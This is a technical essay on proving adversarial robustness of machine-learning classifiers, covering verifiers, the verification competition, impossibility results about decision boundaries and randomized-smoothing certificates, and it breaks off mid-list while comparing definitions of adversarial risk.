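# Adversarial Robustness and the Set of Possible Inputs: Impossibility Results and the Assumptions Behind Them

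## What a robustness proof says and which inputs it covers

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if its answer stays the same when its input changes slightly, but many accurate models are not robust. Researchers have known since about 2013 that an image classifier can switch labels after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice, and models that sort text or score financial records have the same weakness. Researchers can attack a model and count how often it fails, or try to prove that no small change can alter its answer. Any such proof covers a particular set of inputs, and researchers disagree about which set that should be.

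### Local robustness

A classifier is a function κ that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a row of features, such as the colour values of an image's pixels or the answers on a form. Feature space, F, is the set of all rows that the classifier can mathematically accept, whether or not they could ever occur. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, and almost every point in that feature space would look like static to a person. The decision boundary is the set of points in F where the classifier's label changes.

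Whether a change counts as small depends on how one measures distance. For two inputs x and v, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, list the usual measures, among them:

- the largest single change, l∞: the maximum of |xᵢ − vᵢ| over all features i;
- the Euclidean distance, l₂: the square root of the sum of (xᵢ − vᵢ)²;
- the number of features changed, l₀.

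The radius ε is the largest distance that a robustness claim allows, and the points within that distance of an input form a ball around it. One benchmark for 32-by-32 images uses l∞ with ε = 2/255, which lets every colour value of every pixel change simultaneously, each by up to two steps on a 255-step scale. Under l₀, a few pixels may change completely, but the others must stay the same. Neither way of measuring distance fits records of people or transactions well. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that "too small to notice" has no clear meaning for such data, and that it is better to measure a change by its cost to the person making it.

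Call the original input v the base point, and the nearby input x into which someone changes it the perturbed point. The classifier is locally robust at v if

∀x ∈ F: ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε → κ(x) = κ(v).

The formula means that every point within the radius of v gets the same label as v. A perturbed point within the radius that gets a different label is an adversarial example. Local robustness doesn't require the label to be correct, so a model that labels a cat "dog" at every point within the radius is locally robust there.

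### Verifiers, attacks and certificates

A program cannot test every point in a ball individually, because with real-valued features there are infinitely many. A verifier instead searches the whole ball for a counterexample. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote a neural network as a system of equations, then added the conditions that x lies within the radius of v and that the network gives x a different label from v. A solver looks for values that satisfy all of these constraints. Any solution gives an adversarial example, which anyone can check by running the network. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network is locally robust at v.

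The difficulty comes from the network's non-linear parts, its rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once each unit's state is fixed as passing or zeroing, the problem is linear and standard methods solve it quickly. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every instance could also be used to solve many other problems with no known fast solution. Their algorithm works on the linear part first and splits the problem into cases only when it has to.

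They tried it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, a family of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. On one network they picked five arbitrary base points and tested several radii at each. At the first point, the solver found adversarial examples at radii 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that there were none at 0.025. At the fifth point, it proved the network robust up to a radius of 0.1. That proof took about four hours, compared with six seconds for a radius of 0.01 at the same point. Robustness therefore varies across feature space, and each proof covers only inputs within the tested radius of its base point.

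Today's strongest verifiers start by computing a lower limit, valid over the entire ball, on how far the score of the original label stays ahead of every other label's score. A limit above zero proves that the label stays the same throughout the ball. But the computed limit can be lower than the true minimum, so a verifier can fail to prove a true result. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1. Its output ranges from 0 to 2, but the bounding method gives a range from 0 to 3, so it could not confirm that the output stays below 2.5. Verifiers usually handle this by splitting the region into pieces and bounding each piece again, until the bounds are tight enough or time runs out. Because the search can end without an answer, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural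 Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function with three possible values: 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive search.

Such programs compete in an annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples in the main track, with one wrong verdict. It proved all 18 claims about an image network with 138 million parameters. Many searches remain inconclusive on networks trained for robustness. On six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 local robustness claims were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

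An attack also searches for an adversarial example, typically by repeatedly making small changes to the input in the direction that most reduces the original label's lead. Finding one proves that the network isn't robust within the ball, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because the attack may have searched the wrong part of the ball. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) deliberately trained networks to misclassify certain planted points and to resist attack everywhere else nearby, then discarded every case in which a stronger attack could still find an adversarial example. That left 206 planted adversarial examples across 26 networks. A certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that the answer is constant within a stated radius. A planted point inside that radius makes such a proof impossible, but an attack can still fail to find the point.

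Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. The planted examples exposed errors in three well-established tools, including α,β-CROWN. Zhou and colleagues also note that in the 2023 contest, one tool reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark on vision transformers (a type of image network), and the proofs later turned out to be unsound. In 2026 another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances of the transformer benchmark, while the runner-up reported 123. ACT may simply be better, but the scoring can't rule out unsound proofs, because the organisers count a proof as wrong only when somebody produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed most instances in which attacks succeed.

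Earlier editions of that contest accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated input limits by a tiny numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance enlarges the set of inputs, so one tool could correctly prove the original claim while another correctly refuted the same claim for the larger set. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the input limits exactly.

### Two points, two restrictions

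Global robustness is local robustness at every base point, with one radius for all:

∀v ∈ F, ∀x ∈ F: ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε → κ(x) = κ(v).

The global formula visibly differs from the local one only in the extra "∀v", but this makes it a claim about pairs of points rather than about one free point, x. A verifier therefore has to run two copies of the network side by side, one for each member of the pair. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports local proofs that worked for networks with several hundred nodes and global proofs that worked for networks with a few dozen. The second copy is only part of the reason for this gap. Most ReLUs stay in one state throughout a small ball, so the solver has many fewer cases to check, but few ReLUs do so across a large region.

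With two points in the formula there are two places to put a restriction. Let B be the set of permitted base points and P the set of permitted perturbed points:

∀v ∈ B, ∀x ∈ P: ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε → κ(x) = κ(v).

Local robustness takes B to be a single point and P to be all of F. The simplest form of global robustness takes both to be all of F. On continuous features, no classifier with more than one label can satisfy this form, because some nearby points always lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Verifiers of global properties therefore use a modified definition. Katz and colleagues require nearby points to have similar scores, but not the same label. Athavale and colleagues still require the same label, but use the network's confidence (its top score, rescaled to read as a probability) to restrict which points the requirement covers.

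The paper compares two versions of the property. The first, from earlier work, restricts B to inputs that the network classifies with confidence above a threshold and leaves P unrestricted. The second requires both the base point and the perturbed point to clear the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. The first version counts this pair as a violation. The second does not, on the reasoning that a user would send a 60% answer to a human anyway. The second version is therefore easier to satisfy, but its guarantee excludes cases in which a small change makes the network unsure. The earlier verifier for such properties handled networks with 15 ReLUs, and the new one handles 500.

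Verifiers described as "global" usually cover only a box within the feature space, meaning a region with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines global robustness over such a box, and Athavale and colleagues assume the same shape. Because a box limits each feature separately, it cannot exclude a combination of values that are each acceptable alone, and in tabular data most of the problems come from such combinations.

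### Three assumptions about inputs

Izza and Marques-Silva call an input viable if a claim about the model has to account for it, and distinguish three views of which inputs are viable. In the first, *unconstrained inputs*, every point in feature space is viable, and local robustness is defined as above.

The second is *constrained inputs*. Explicit rules say which points count, and the predicate ξ(x) is true when x obeys them:

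∀x ∈ F: [ξ(x) ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε] → κ(x) = κ(v).

The third is *distribution-restricted inputs*, where x comes from a probability distribution D that someone has specified or estimated from data:

S_ς(x ∼ D): [‖x − v‖ ≤ ε] → κ(x) = κ(v).

Here S_ς replaces "for all". It stands for sampling from D up to a target confidence ς, and the paper leaves it informal. A workable reading is that, among draws from D that land in the ball, a share of at least ς gets the same label as v. (The words "that land in the ball" matter. An if-then statement is automatically true of any draw that lands elsewhere, and in high dimensions nearly all of them do.)

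A small example shows how the three differ. An imaginary lender's form has three fields: age (19, 40 or 65), years in work (0 or 20) and status (employed or retired), so feature space has twelve points. The base point is a 40-year-old employee with 20 years in work, whom the model approves. With a radius of one changed field, the ball contains the base point and four other records.

| Age | Years in work | Status | Model's answer | Can such a person exist? | Share of past applications in the ball |
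|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | employed | approve | yes | 70% |
| 65 | 20 | employed | approve | yes | 18% |
| 40 | 0 | employed | approve | yes | 11.5% |
| 40 | 20 | retired | refuse | yes | 0.5% |
| 19 | 20 | employed | refuse | no | 0% |

With unconstrained inputs, the model has two adversarial examples, so it is not locally robust at the base point. A rule that nobody starts work before 16 excludes the 19-year-old with two decades of experience, but one adversarial example remains, so the model is still not locally robust. If robustness is measured over the distribution of past applications with a target of 99%, the model passes, because it approves 99.5% of the applications in the ball.

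The lender could also make the proof succeed under the second assumption by adding a rule that nobody retires before 50. The proof would be correct, but it would cover the wrong set of people. A soldier can retire at 40 after twenty years' service, and the model would refuse that soldier's loan.

That extra rule mistakenly treats an unlikely record as an impossible one. A record is *possible* if it can occur at all. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) uses the term "prohibitive" constraints for rules that mark out regions where no observation can exist. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) gives an example from real credit data, a rule that ties an applicant's number of open accounts to the total number of accounts. A record is *likely* if it occurs often under some distribution. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Izza and Marques-Silva stress that a distribution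 makes inputs more or less likely but never rules one out. *Plausible* is a looser word for what an informed person would accept as genuine, and it matches neither of the others. A 65-year-old employee with no years in work is possible, but implausible enough that a loan officer would probably check. An annual income of exactly 31,417 is plausible but unlikely, as any exact figure is.

Which inputs are possible also depends on how data reaches the model. No 19-year-old has worked for twenty years, but anyone can type those numbers into a web form, and the model will receive them unless a check rejects the entry.

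*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of proof-based methods for explaining a model's decisions, notes that most such work tacitly treats all inputs as possible and that the true rules for which inputs are possible are usually unknown. It suggests inferring these rules from the training data. That would be risky in the lender's case. A sample of 100 past applications from the ball has about a 61% chance of containing no early retiree, and a program learning from such a sample could easily produce a rule that excludes early retirees.

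### Which field starts where

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software, usually starts with all inputs or with explicit rules about which inputs are allowed, while machine learning usually starts with a distribution. Izza and Marques-Silva draw this contrast and favor unconstrained inputs for most of their argument, partly because the most rigorous tools already assume them. The conference version adds that a distribution estimated today may not describe future inputs. Some authors make the choice in passing. For example, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), on verifying deployed networks, notes that applications often restrict the input to a subset, but then allows every input.

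In practice the two starting points are combined. The third formula above puts the distribution on x, the perturbed point, but most robustness work in machine learning puts it on v, the base point. The standard objective for training a robust network, as Zhou and colleagues write it, takes the worst loss over every perturbation within the radius of each base point, then averages over base points drawn from the distribution. Similarly, for many benchmarks in the verification contest, the organisers or proposers draw base points from a set of test images, and the verifier must cover the entire ball around each one, including images with added static.

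A counterexample can be hard to interpret when the perturbed point doesn't have to be a realistic input. One contest benchmark concerns a filter for sentences sent to chatbots. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks boxes of these lists, each just large enough to hold a sentence and its rephrasings. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of numbers that the filter misclassifies, but it need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

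A few benchmarks do not use a sampled base point. The aircraft networks must meet conditions over whole regions of their input space. For instance, the system must advise a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another set of benchmarks, on the safety of control systems with two to six state variables, requires a proof that covers every state within fixed bounds. Ladner and colleagues note that most existing benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods of data samples or part of the state space.

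## Why no useful classifier is robust at every input

A classifier that uses more than one label has to switch between them somewhere, and it cannot be robust where it switches. Izza and Marques-Silva give a short proof of this and conclude that much of the work on verifying and certifying robustness is mistaken. The proof is correct, but it doesn't support their strongest conclusions.

### The boundary argument

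Take two inputs, v₁ and v₂, to which the classifier gives different labels, a and b. Every point on the straight line between them has the form

z = v₁ + t(v₂ − v₁), with t between 0 and 1.

Since the label is a at v₁ and b at v₂, there is a point z* on this line where the label first stops being a on the way from v₁ to v₂. Every point before z* has the label a, and points with a different label lie either at z* itself or arbitrarily close beyond it. Every ball around z*, however small, therefore contains points with different labels, so the classifier is not robust at z* for any positive radius.

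Izza and Marques-Silva assume real-valued features and a distance such as l₂ or l∞. They state three results for every classifier that is not constant:

- It is not globally robust, whatever the radius.
- It has at least one point at which it is not locally robust, whatever the radius.
- Nobody can certify its robustness, whatever the radius.

The result about certification also depends on what "certify" means, which is disputed. The observation about boundaries is older than Izza and Marques-Silva's paper. Sun, Zhang and colleagues had already objected in *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (2020) that no network can satisfy a definition that fails near the boundary, and Izza and Marques-Silva credit a 2021 paper with a similar remark. Their own paper adds conclusions about testing and certification.

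The example has one feature and five training points, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. Training with a standard software library produced the rule "answer 1 if 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0, otherwise 0". The rule classifies all five points correctly, and its answer switches at x ≈ 0.6946. The largest safe radius at each training point is its distance from that threshold.

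| Training point | Class | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 0.6946 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3946 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2946 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.0054 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.3054 |

Checking only these five points would show the model to be robust at all of them for any radius below about 0.0054. At the threshold, it is not robust for any positive radius, because it outputs 1 there and 0 immediately below.

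The radius at 0.7 is tiny because the software happened to put the threshold close to it. A threshold of 0.55, midway between the classes, would give both 0.4 and 0.7 a radius of 0.15, but no radius would work at 0.55 itself. Better training can move the boundary away from the data but cannot remove it.

At a fixed radius, the model also fails at points near the threshold. With a radius of 0.005, it fails between about 0.690 and 0.700, which is 1% of the range from 0 to 1. With a radius of 0.1, it fails on 20% of that range, including at the training point 0.7. The proof shows that this region exists, but not how much of feature space it fills or whether realistic inputs fall inside it.

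### Features that change in steps

A similar argument works for categorical features, even though no straight line connects the inputs. If we replace the features of v₁ with those of v₂ one at a time, the label changes at some step, and the records before and after that step differ in a single feature. So under l₀, which counts changed features, every non-constant classifier fails to be robust at some input for any radius of 1 or more. The imaginary lender's model fails in this way when it approves a 40-year-old employee with 20 years in work and refuses a retired person with the same age and experience. At a radius below 1, no feature can change, so every classifier is robust at every input.

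The same holds when inputs are rounded to a fixed step. If the radius is at least one step, the classifier is not robust at some input. For colour values on a 255-step scale, the benchmark radius of 2/255 is two steps, so the argument applies.

With real-valued features, a single point fails at every positive radius, whereas with stepped features, every point is robust at a radius smaller than one step. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a network running on a computer strictly belongs to the stepped case, although its steps are extremely small.

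### The premises

The argument has five premises: the classifier is not constant, the domain is connected, robustness is required at every point, the same radius applies to all points, and any change of label is a failure. If any one of them is dropped, the conclusion either fails or becomes much weaker.

A constant classifier is globally robust at every radius. It is also useless, which is why the result is about useful classifiers.

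The domain counts as connected here if a series of steps, each no longer than the radius, can lead from an input with one label to an input with another without leaving the domain. A classifier is globally robust exactly when no such series exists. Suppose that in the example all inputs, original or perturbed, must lie between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.7 and 1. The learned model is then globally robust at any radius below 0.3, because no step that short can cross the gap. If the restriction applies only to original inputs, a perturbed input may land in the gap, and the safe radius drops back to about 0.0054. Restricting the input domain can therefore make a classifier globally robust, but only if the restriction also excludes perturbed inputs near the boundary.

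If only selected base points count, a classifier can easily be robust at all of them. Izza and Marques-Silva reject this restriction, arguing that people who knew all the inputs in advance would not need machine learning. In the 2025 conference version, they add that checking robustness on a fixed test set defeats the purpose of learning. This is a good objection to treating the test set as the whole input domain. But researchers mostly use a test set as a sample, to estimate how often a model will do well on future inputs, just as they use accuracy on test images to estimate accuracy on new ones.

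A definition of robustness also doesn't have to use the same radius at every point. In their 2017 paper on robustness proofs, Katz and colleagues noted that a point deep inside a class should have a large radius, while even a tiny one may be acceptable near a boundary. If each input's radius equals its distance from the threshold, every number in the example has a positive radius except the boundary point, 0.6946, so a guarantee with varying radii still has to make an exception there.

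Finally, one can stop counting every change of label as a failure. A model may decline to answer near the boundary, or the definition may tolerate a switch between two labels whose scores were almost equal. Sun and colleagues instead count a region as adversarial only if it is a small isolated island of one class, or a spur of one class that takes up little of the ball drawn around it. An ordinary boundary between two large regions therefore doesn't count. The user has to choose how small an island or spur must be, and the method needs a special type of network, which scored about 95% on handwritten digits where ordinary networks of the same size scored about 98%. The method also uses random samples to find which regions touch and to estimate their volumes, so its result for a whole network is weaker than a proof.

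### Searching for counterexamples by computer

Izza and Marques-Silva also ran experiments, using a solver to look for two inputs within the radius of each other that get different labels.

The 2023 version covers 13 binarized networks, whose units output one of only two values, so logic solvers can handle them quickly. Eight classify handwritten digits and five classify small colour photographs, and they have between 1,100 and 6,244 neurons. Judging by their names, eight of the 13 were trained against attacks. The solver searched each network for a counterexample twice, once with a single feature changed and once with every feature free to move by one rounding step. It found one in all 26 searches. On a laptop, 22 of the searches took less than six seconds and the slowest took 158 seconds.

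These radii are the smallest the rounding allows, but they aren't all visually small. For the digit networks, one step is 0.61, more than half of the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1.

The 2025 version reports results for five ordinary networks, using the verifier Marabou with a limit of one hour per search. All radii are measured in the l∞ norm.

| Network | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.001 |
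|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (TinyTaxiNet) | found in 0.07 s | found in 0.07 s | found in 0.11 s |
| Handwritten digits, dense | found in 0.9 s | found in 0.9 s | found in 1.8 s |
| Road signs, dense | found in 42.5 s | found in 28.7 s | found in 50.6 s |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | time ran out | not reported | not reported |
| Colour photographs, convolutional | time ran out | not reported | not reported |

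A proved theorem doesn't need experimental support, and no outcome of the search could have counted against it, although the paper presents these results as confirming its theory. Counterexamples exist for the convolutional networks too, so the two timeouts show only that Marabou failed to find any within the hour, not that those networks might be globally robust.

The experiments measure how quickly a solver can find a pair of points that must exist. For small networks, this takes seconds, even at a radius of 0.001. The solver could choose both points anywhere in feature space, so they need not look like digits or road signs, and two images of static would also count as a counterexample.

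### Proofs at a chosen point

In 2023, Izza and Marques-Silva called the usual way of testing robustness "invariably misguided" and efforts at certification "necessarily futile". They wrote that any classifier declared locally robust on the basis of sampled inputs is "guaranteed not to be so". Their main example of such testing was the annual verification contest.

This doesn't follow from their proof, which establishes only that the classifier is not locally robust at some point v. A verifier can still establish that the same classifier is locally robust at a particular point v₀, within a particular radius. In the example, if v₀ = 1.0 and the radius is 0.3, every number from 0.7 to 1.3 gets the answer 1, because the switch at 0.6946 is outside that range.

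The sentence would be true if "locally robust" meant "locally robust at every point", but that is global robustness. Elsewhere, the same paper correctly makes the weaker point that successful proofs at selected points do not amount to global robustness.

Their own proposal for using verifiers depends on proofs at a chosen point. It explains a model's answer at v by finding a small set of features that is enough to determine that answer. The method starts with all features fixed at their values in v and frees them one at a time. After each feature is freed, a verifier looks for an adversarial example within the radius that leaves the fixed features unchanged. If it finds one, the method fixes that feature again. The feature stays free only if the verifier proves that no such example exists. The features still fixed at the end are the explanation. If the boundary argument made these proofs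 false, the explanations would be false as well.

The contest does not treat proofs at sampled points as verdicts on whole networks either. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines each instance as one network, one property and a time limit. The property might be that a digit classifier is robust within a given radius of a single image. Ladner and colleagues use the same definition for 2026. A tool earns 10 points for either a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong result. One would expect this equal credit for proving and refuting robustness in a contest that ranks verifiers, not networks.

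Until a new version was released in 2026, the contest's standard file format could not directly express properties that involve running the same network twice, such as global robustness.

Izza and Marques-Silva describe the contest's inputs both as random samples of feature space and as random samples of existing datasets. For images, randomly sampling feature space would produce almost nothing but static. Only the second description is correct for most of the image benchmarks.

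According to the VNN-COMP website, benchmarks proposed for 2026 should include "seed-based instance generation", in which a program uses a random number to pick the test cases. In 2025, participants had to settle their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. Both rules make it harder to tune a tool to known inputs, but neither involves searching for points on the decision boundary.

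Izza and Marques-Silva also present sampling as a dilemma in which it either misses the bad points, and the tester wrongly concludes that the model is robust, or hits one, and the model fails. A random draw will almost certainly miss points exactly on the boundary. But at a fixed radius the bad points include everything in the strip around the boundary, and test images regularly fall into that strip. A tester who finds adversarial examples for 30 of 100 images has learned something about how often the model fails, without claiming that it is robust everywhere.

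Very close to the boundary, an input's label can be uncertain because networks run in finite-precision arithmetic. Two correct programs may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different scores. To allow for this, the 2026 contest gives full points to a counterexample whose input obeys the limits exactly, even if its output misses the required condition by up to 0.0001. The organisers do not use such a counterexample to penalise another tool that reported a proof. The boundary argument's switching point is therefore exact only in an idealised network that computes with real numbers.

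Izza and Marques-Silva softened their wording for the 2025 conference. They now call the usual tests "invariably inconclusive" instead of misguided, and say attempts at certification "can be ineffective" instead of necessarily futile. In their conclusion, they now link the pitfalls of certification to unconstrained inputs. "Inconclusive" is fair if the question is whether a network is robust everywhere, since no finite number of local proofs can settle that. But they kept the 2023 sentence with "guaranteed not to be so", which is still wrong.

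### What "certified" means

The claim that nobody can certify robustness rests on a definition from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They call a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input x, one can easily obtain a guarantee that its prediction is "constant within some set around x", often a ball. Izza and Marques-Silva translate this into the formula for global robustness, with one radius for all inputs:

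∃r > 0, ∀v, ∀x: ‖x − v‖ ≤ r → κ(x) = κ(v).

But the phrase "some set around x" allows a different set for each input. A more natural translation lets the radius depend on v:

∀v, ∃r > 0, ∀x: ‖x − v‖ ≤ r → κ(x) = κ(v).

The two formulas differ only in the order of "∃r" and "∀v", but the five-point example fails completely under the first and at only one number under the second.

Cohen and colleagues' method, randomized smoothing, shows that they meant a varying radius. It builds a new classifier from any existing one. To classify an input, the new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small shift of the input cannot change it, because the distributions of noisy copies around the original and shifted inputs largely overlap.

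With two classes, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same at every l₂ distance below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability of the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, an input with p = 0.9 gets a radius of about 0.64 and an input with p = 0.6 gets about 0.13. At p = 0.5, where the two answers tie, the radius is zero.

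The paper's results also make little sense if a single radius applies to all inputs. Cohen and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the model correctly classifies 49% of test images with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 12% with a certified radius of at least 3. They chose the noise level separately for each radius.

They write that a linear classifier with two classes, the kind of model Izza and Marques-Silva use as their example, is "already certifiable", because the distance from any input x to the boundary is |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. No change smaller than this distance can alter the answer. With the numbers from the five-point example, the formula gives a radius of about 0.0054 at x = 0.7, the same radius that Izza and Marques-Silva found there. Izza and Marques-Silva treat the model as proof that certification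 fails, but it would count as certifiable under the definition they quote.

The criticism is right that no useful classifier can have a positive radius at every input, even if the radius varies. At 0.6946, the formula gives a radius of zero. Cohen and colleagues leave the smoothed classifier undefined where two answers tie, and their program may return no certificate. The definition therefore needs an exception for inputs on the boundary. For a linear classifier this exception is tiny, because the boundary has no volume and an input drawn from a smooth distribution has zero probability of landing on it.

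In a footnote to the 2025 version, Izza and Marques-Silva object to saying that methods based on sampling certify anything, because they take "certify" to mean stating formally that something is correct. They also group randomized smoothing with methods that sample inputs from an inferred distribution. That grouping is mistaken, because randomized smoothing adds noise chosen by the designer to whatever input arrives, without estimating which inputs are likely, and its theorem holds for every input and every original classifier.

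Sampling introduces a small chance of error because the program estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues capped this chance at 0.1% per certificate. A correct certificate covers every perturbed point within the radius, not just 99.9% of them. Someone who reserves "certified" for mathematical certainty can fairly object to the 0.1%, but that objection doesn't apply to verifiers that give ordinary proofs, and it doesn't concern decision boundaries.

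### Limiting the change in confidence

The relaxed definition of global robustness that Katz and colleagues gave in 2017, which asks for similar scores and not for the same label, avoids the boundary problem. Let C_ℓ(x) be the network's score for label ℓ at input x, which they call its confidence, and let D be the region that the guarantee must cover. With radius ε and tolerance τ, they require

∀v ∈ D, ∀x ∈ D: ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε → |C_ℓ(x) − C_ℓ(v)| < τ, for every label ℓ.

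Sun and colleagues criticized the Reluplex paper by Katz and colleagues on the grounds that no network can satisfy the definition. But that paper also limits how much the network's outputs can change, not whether the label can change, so the objection does not apply to it.

The five-point model shows how a network can meet this requirement everywhere and still switch labels. Let its score for class 1 be 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 and its score for class 0 always be zero. Moving x by 0.01 changes the class 1 score by about 0.0093, so the model satisfies the definition on the whole number line with ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.01. But the class 1 score is −0.0043 at x = 0.69 and 0.0050 at x = 0.70, so the label changes from 0 to 1 between them.

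The same thing happens in any network whose scores change by at most some fixed number L times the distance the input moves. Moving any input by up to ε then changes each score by at most L × ε, which is within any tolerance above L × ε. Every ReLU network has such an L, because its scores are continuous and consist of finitely many linear pieces. Its label switches where two scores cross, and near a crossing a tiny change in the scores can put the other label ahead.

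Under the relaxed definition, the label still stays the same near any input where the network is confident enough. Suppose the top label's score at v is at least 2τ higher than every other label's. Within the radius, that score falls by less than τ and every other score rises by less than τ, so the top label stays the same. In the example, four of the five training points have a lead of at least 0.27, far above the required 0.02, so their labels do not change within a radius of 0.01. The lead at 0.7 is only 0.005, and the label there changes within that radius.

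Izza and Marques-Silva object that a limit on scores is of little interest for classification, since a small change in score can still change the class. This matters less when a person or another program sees the scores, because they can notice a near tie and check again. A pilot who receives only the advice "turn right" or "no conflict" can't tell that the scores were close.

τ also has no meaning without a fixed scale for the scores. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 leaves every label unchanged, but the network then satisfies the definition with a tolerance 100 times smaller. A small τ is therefore significant only if it is small compared with the network's usual leads.

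The relaxed definition also doesn't make verification easier in principle. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) compares two properties at a single input: keeping the same label and keeping the outputs within a tolerance. It proves that, for ReLU networks and l∞ distances, a question about either property can be quickly rewritten as a question about the other on a modified network.

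Because global proofs worked only for very small networks, Katz and colleagues recommended using the confidence limit locally, around one base point at a time. They tried this on one of the aircraft networks, with a radius of 0.018 at five arbitrary points. The network passed at three points with τ = 0.01, at four with τ = 0.02, and at all five with τ = 0.03. The proof for τ = 0.03 at the hardest point took more than ten hours of sequential computation, or about two and a half hours on five machines. They left open how to choose the base points, the radius and the tolerance.

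## A changed answer and a wrong answer

Under the boundary argument, every change of label within the radius is a failure, but sometimes the right answer changes too. A few pen strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a model that answers "3" before the change and "8" after it is right both times. Part of the impossibility therefore comes from how error is defined. If an error means a wrong answer rather than a changed one, a classifier that uses several labels can be correct on every input.

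### Two measures of risk

Suppose that every input x has a true label c(x), and that base points v come from a probability distribution D. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two measures of how easily a small change can make a model κ fail. Changed-label risk is the chance that someone can move v to a nearby point x where the model's answer differs from the true label of v:

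Pr[∃x: ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε and κ(x) ≠ c(v)], with v drawn from D.

Wrong-label risk is the chance that someone can move v to a nearby point x where the model's answer differs from the true label of x itself:

Pr[∃x: ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε and κ(x) ≠ c(x)], with v drawn from D.

The paper calls these "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball". A classifier identical to c has a wrong-label risk of zero at every radius and under every distribution. Its label still changes at the boundary, but each change is correct. This helps only someone who already has c, and there are separate impossibility theorems about learning c from examples.

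Parity functions show how far the two measures can differ. A parity function returns 1 if certain positions in a string of bits hold an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If it uses all three bits, it returns 1 for 010 and 0 for 110. Flipping any one of the bits it uses always changes the result. So if an attacker can flip a single bit, the true function measured against itself has a changed-label risk of 1 and a wrong-label risk of 0, whatever the distribution.

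A useless model does better on changed-label risk. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, notes that if all strings are equally likely, a model that always answers 0 has a changed-label risk of only 1/2. No model can have a lower risk. Each string can be paired with the one that differs from it in a single relevant bit, and the two have different true labels. A model that gives one string's true label at every nearby string must therefore be wrong at the other string in the pair.

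The same happens with more ordinary rules. Suppose a lender should approve an application exactly when it includes three documents, each independently present half the time. Removing a document changes the true rule's answer for the 1/8 of applicants who have all three, and adding the missing document changes it for the 3/8 who lack exactly one, so the rule's changed-label risk is 1/2. A model that refuses everyone fails only on the 1/8 who should be approved. Gourdeau proves that refusing everyone has a lower changed-label risk than the true rule for every rule of this form, when all strings are equally likely and one bit may change.

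Changed-label risk can also be zero when wrong-label risk is not. Suppose the five training points used earlier (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) are equally likely, the true label switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and the radius is 0.12. The input 0.4 can then move as far as 0.52, just past the true boundary, and 0.7 can move down to 0.58.

| Classifier | Answers 1 from | Changed-label risk | Wrong-label risk |
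|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| Model with a midway threshold | 0.55 | 0% | 20% |
| Model from the software library | 0.6946 | 20% | 40% |

The midway model outputs 0 everywhere from 0.4 to 0.52, so its changed-label risk is zero, but that answer is wrong between 0.5 and 0.52.

### Three comparisons

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare with the model's answer at the perturbed point:

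- prediction change: the model's own answer at the base point;
- corrupted instance: the true label of the base point;
- error region: the true label of the perturbed point.

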